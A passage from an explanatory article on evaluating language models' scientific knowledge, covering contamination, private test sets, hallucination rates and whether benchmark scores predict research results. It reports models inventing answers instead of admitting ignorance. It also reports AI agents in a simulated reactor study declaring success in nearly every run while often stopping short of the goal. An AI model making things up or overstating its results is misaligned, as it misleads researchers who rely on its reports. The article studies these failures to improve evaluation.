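| High | A search found the reference answer | Read the search log and block pages about the benchmark |
| High | Fluent writing impressed the graders | Reduce a sample of answers to plain lists of claims and regrade them |
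| High | The grader was lenient | Mix in answers of known quality |

Settings can affect a score more than the choice of model. Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Maximum effort cost about ten times as much per task. The leading model in that comparison scored one point lower at low effort than Claude Haiku 5.5, a much cheaper model, did at maximum effort. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so effort probably has less effect on questions of pure recall.

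The runs with and without search are most useful when compared question by question. If the model succeeds only with search, it lacked the fact but could find it. If it succeeds only without search, a bad source probably misled it. Failure in both runs is a reason to reread the question. Recall and search are not independent. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model has to understand a field's acronyms and context before it can search efficiently.

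Ambiguous questions can easily produce false failures. An early draft of one benchmark question asked, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, so a model could name a correct one and still lose the mark. The revised question specifies a Privy Council case from 2020.

A lenient grader is hardest to notice when it shares the tested model's mistakes. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, asked four leading models from different companies 22 questions about making metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. On four of the questions, all four models made the same mistake. An automated grader that makes the same mistake could accept the wrong answer unless an expert's reference contradicts it, and a second model's approval is little evidence that the answer is correct. The answers of known quality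 should therefore include mistakes that several models make.

### Contamination and private questions

Small public benchmarks are especially vulnerable to contamination. If a model would pass a share $s$ of the questions on its own and has memorised the answers to a random share $m$, its expected score is

$$s + m(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 50% and $m$ is 20%, the score rises to 60%. In a 70-question benchmark, this takes only 14 memorised answers, which can all be on a single web page.

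Such an increase is also hard to detect. If the organisers write 70 new questions and the model scores 50% on them, 10 points lower than on the old ones, the difference has a standard error of 8.4 points, so it could be due to chance. Even an unlimited number of new questions would only reduce the standard error to 5.9 points, because the 70 old questions contribute that much uncertainty. With 3,000 old and 3,000 new questions, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the same increase would be obvious.

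The new questions might also be harder than the old ones. To check this, the organisers can give both sets to a model whose training ended before the old questions came out. If that model does equally well on both while a newer one does better on the old set, contamination is a likely explanation.

Altering individual questions is often a more sensitive test for memorised answers. For example, the organisers could change ALDbench's question about magnesium fluoride to ask about aluminium fluoride. A model that had merely learned from the preprint to reject sulfur hexafluoride would then answer wrongly, because sulfur hexafluoride plasma does work for aluminium fluoride.

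Newly written tests avoid the problem for a while. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills on two new benchmarks as well as existing ones, because earlier exposure to known software flaws could have affected results on the existing ones.

Keeping the questions private gives longer protection. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to hidden test sets in September 2026 to prevent gaming, and from October these and tests with hidden answers made up 60% of its index. Its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, has a small public subset. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that when that version launched, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

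That close match is a useful baseline for detecting contamination. If later models do clearly better on the public questions than on the private ones, they were probably trained on the public ones. The match doesn't show that the test will resist contamination, because the firm had calibrated the public subset to give the same results as the private one, and it compared the two at launch, before developers had time to train models on the new public questions.

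Keeping a test's questions and answers private makes errors harder to find. FutureHouse could dispute the reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because it could read them, and outsiders can't read the answers to a private test. They also can't judge whether the questions represent the field or favour the organisers' own research. Even private questions aren't fully secret, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

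Jackson and colleagues published 10% of their original 6,000 questions. They consider those 600 enough for an overall impression but too few for scores on single subjects. For a 70-question benchmark, 10% would be seven questions, hardly enough to judge its quality. A small team could publish 20 questions with answers and grades, and let two or three outside specialists read the other 50 in confidence. Once the benchmark is out of date, the team can publish everything. If the team also released a cryptographic hash of the hidden file at the start, anyone could later verify that the questions had not changed.

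### Not knowing and guessing

A model that can't answer a question may admit it or make something up. Both lower an accuracy score equally, although a made-up answer can waste weeks of a researcher's time. The AA-Omniscience benchmark distinguishes between them. Its current version has 3,000 questions with short, exact answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The model can't search for answers. In the original version, the model was instructed that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

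A second model then labels each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted.

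The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect replies among all the replies that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

Here $i$ is the number of incorrect replies, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of questions not attempted. The test also has a net score, the percentage of correct replies minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. The next table combines results for three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) with those for Claude Fable 5.1 from the benchmark's page. Opus 5.5's correct replies, Fable 5.1's hallucination rate and the numbers of wrong and other replies were calculated from the published figures. Counts are per 100 questions, and rounding affects some of them.

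| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Wrong | Partially correct or not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 4–5 | 37–38 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |

Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable gives 20 more correct answers and 20 more wrong answers per 100 questions. They tie only because the net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, Argon leads by 44 to 24. If wrong answers do no harm because the user checks everything, Fable leads by 68 to 48.

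Not all of the newest models hallucinate less than their predecessors. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%. Net scores have still risen rapidly. The best model in Jackson and colleagues' first results, from November 2025, scored 4.8. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a slightly harder set of questions.

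The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, and is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the more reliable models. But it got only 16% of the questions right, so it gave a wrong answer to 26% of the other 84%, or about 22 questions in 100. Most of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. Opus 5.5 has nearly twice the hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, because there are fewer questions it fails to get right. Even a rate near zero is useless if the model answers hardly anything. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, 1%, belonged to the very small model MiniCPM5-1B.

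Models with equal knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the people, places and other things in the questions. Llama gave false descriptions of 30% and declined to describe the rest, while Gemma gave false descriptions of 59% and declined almost none.

A model's score also depends on its instructions. In a 50-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o gave no unsupported answers when it was instructed to abstain if it lacked evidence, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. ALDbench gave the same model no such instruction, so its invented recipes partly reflect that omission.

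A wrong answer may be a guess, or it may be a false statement the model learned from a bad source. Asking the same question ten times in fresh sessions helps to distinguish the two. Ten different numbers suggest guessing, while the same wrong number ten times suggests a false belief. However, a model can also make the same guess repeatedly.

AA-Omniscience covers 42 topics, and Jackson and colleagues found that different companies' models led in different subjects, so its results can't replace a test in a narrow field. Its method transfers more easily. The organisers can permit "I don't know" in the prompt and record such replies separately instead of giving them the lowest mark. In long answers, a model usually hedges about single details, so the graders can note whether it expressed doubt about each false statement. It also helps to include a few questions with no known answer, such as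 the growth per cycle of a process that nobody has reported, where the right reply is that there is no published value.

### Knowledge of a disputed field

Some of the systems that answered questions about cuprates presented speculation as accepted science. Organisers could grade answers to disputed questions more objectively if they knew how opinion in the field is divided.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried to measure scientific consensus on superconductivity. They found 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A clustering program and experts then produced a list of nine proposed mechanisms, such as magnetic fluctuations or vibrations of the crystal. A language model scored each paper's support for every mechanism from 0 to 5, guided by 25 examples from experts. It found support for at least one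 mechanism in 5,446 papers, which backed 1.79 mechanisms on average. A reference answer that sorts physicists into camps with one theory each would therefore be too simple.

The results also depend strongly on the material. Papers on cuprates dominate the collection, so pooling them with the rest would make theories popular for cuprates look like the consensus on superconductors in general. The researchers therefore analysed each family of materials separately. Many of the patterns they found agree with what specialists already believe.

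To test how stable the scores were, the team took 50 random papers and varied the instructions, the wording of the papers, the temperature and the model. The overall distribution of scores changed little, and changing the model made the largest difference. But the model found support for a mechanism in only about 30% of the collection, so a typical sample of 50 would contain about 15 such papers, and roughly 27 of its 450 scores would be above zero. The stability is therefore mostly evidence that the models agree on which papers do not support a mechanism, and much weaker evidence that they agree on how strongly a paper supports one.

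Scores can be stable without being accurate, and counts of highly cited papers measure attention as much as agreement. The method could help question writers make sure that a reference answer includes every major theory, but specialists would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. The study can't show that a model knows the debate, because the model read the papers' text instead of recalling it.

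### Whether good answers predict good work

Song and colleagues directly tested whether skill at answering questions carries over to doing research. Specialists in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics chose research projects and broke them into 43 kinds of task, such as working out a molecule's structure from a spectrum. They then collected 1,125 questions on these tasks, with answers that a program could mark.

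The models also worked on eight whole projects. In each round, a model proposed candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a simulator or other program evaluated them. The model then used the results to propose better candidates. This is closer to research than answering a single question is, although everything took place on a computer.

In two of the projects, the models' question scores did not match their project results, and the mismatches were in opposite directions. One project was a search for the metal complex (a metal atom with other molecules attached) with the highest polarisability, which is how easily an electric field shifts its electrons. No model did well on the questions about such complexes, but GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best of 1.37 million candidates within 100 proposals. A random search would have less than one chance in 10,000 of doing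 so.

The other project was retrosynthesis, or planning how to make a molecule by working backwards to simpler ingredients. GPT-5 scored 85% on the retrosynthesis questions, but the leading models did not outperform traditional software at planning complete routes. The models often proposed invalid molecules or reactions. The best language model in this project was the much older GPT-4o.

Song and colleagues conclude that finding a promising direction can matter more than precise knowledge, and they partly credit serendipity. A simpler explanation for the metal complexes is that the questions covered properties, such as oxidation and spin states, that a model may not need to know to find a polarisable complex, and that the simulator corrected the model's wrong ideas after every round. There were also only ten questions on the properties of metal complexes and eight on a related electrical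 property. With ten questions, the margin of error can be as large as 31 points.

In retrosynthesis, small error rates compound across the steps of a route. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets a five-step route completely right only 44% of the time. A benchmark of separate questions measures the accuracy on single steps, but a chemist needs the whole route to be correct.

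The other six projects matched the question scores, according to the paper's descriptions. Sorting both kinds of result into "good" and "poor" gives this picture:

| | Good project results | Poor project results |
|---|---|---|
| Good question scores | 5 | 1 |
| Poor question scores | 1 | 1 |

Question scores and project results agreed on six of the eight projects, but some agreement was likely because most results in each column were good. Cohen's kappa is only 0.33, and pairing the projects and question scores at random would produce at least this much agreement 46% of the time. The sorting is crude, and eight projects are too few to establish whether question scores predict project results, but they do show that a model can do poor work despite a good score or good work despite a poor one.

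The models are now outdated, and Song and colleagues used only one search strategy. Their questions were multiple-choice or short-answer, so the study doesn't show whether expert-graded answers would have predicted the project results better. An expert who read a model's explanation of a whole route might have noticed the invalid steps that separate questions didn't expose.

Yanguas-Gil's January 2026 study, *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave an agent based on OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5 a practical task in thin-film growth, optimising a simulated ALD process. The agent chose how long to expose the surface to each gas, received the resulting growth per cycle, and either tried new times or declared the process finished. It had to reach the plateau where longer exposure no longer adds growth, without wasting time.

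In the simulation, if the second gas has enough time to react, the growth as a share of its maximum is

$$1 - e^{-k_1 t_1}$$

where $t_1$ is the exposure to the first gas in seconds and $k_1$ is the speed of the reaction. For a slow process with $k_1 = 1$, growth reaches 86% of the maximum after two seconds, 95% after three and 98% after four. An agent that tries small increases can therefore mistake a gentle slope for the plateau.

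Yanguas-Gil ran each model ten times on five processes from two starting points, and the agents reported success in 199 of the 200 runs. But for a process in which both reactions were slow, GPT-5's final settings gave on average only 86% of the full growth when it started from very short exposures, compared with 99% when it started from longer ones. o3 averaged 92% when it started from the very short exposures. The chosen times also varied considerably between identical runs. In a real reactor, stopping short of the plateau can make a film uneven, because the film grows more slowly where less gas reaches the surface.

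The agents' written reasoning was generally sound and used the right concepts, including saturation. They would probably have done well on a question about why ALD growth levels off. When they went wrong, it was sometimes because their own earlier choices misled them, not because they didn't know about self-limiting growth, which the prompt had explained. An expert could see this only by comparing the final settings with the true growth curve, because the agents reported success.

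ALDbench tested GPT-4o and the reactor study tested o3 and GPT-5, so their results don't show how well ALDbench scores predict a model's success at finding reactor settings. A team could feasibly compare the two directly by giving five current models the 70 questions and then running each model 20 times on the simulated reactor. Experts would need 87.5 hours to grade the answers at 15 minutes each, and a program can calculate how far every reactor result is from the plateau. Five models would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the team would learn whether the models with the best answers also find the best settings.
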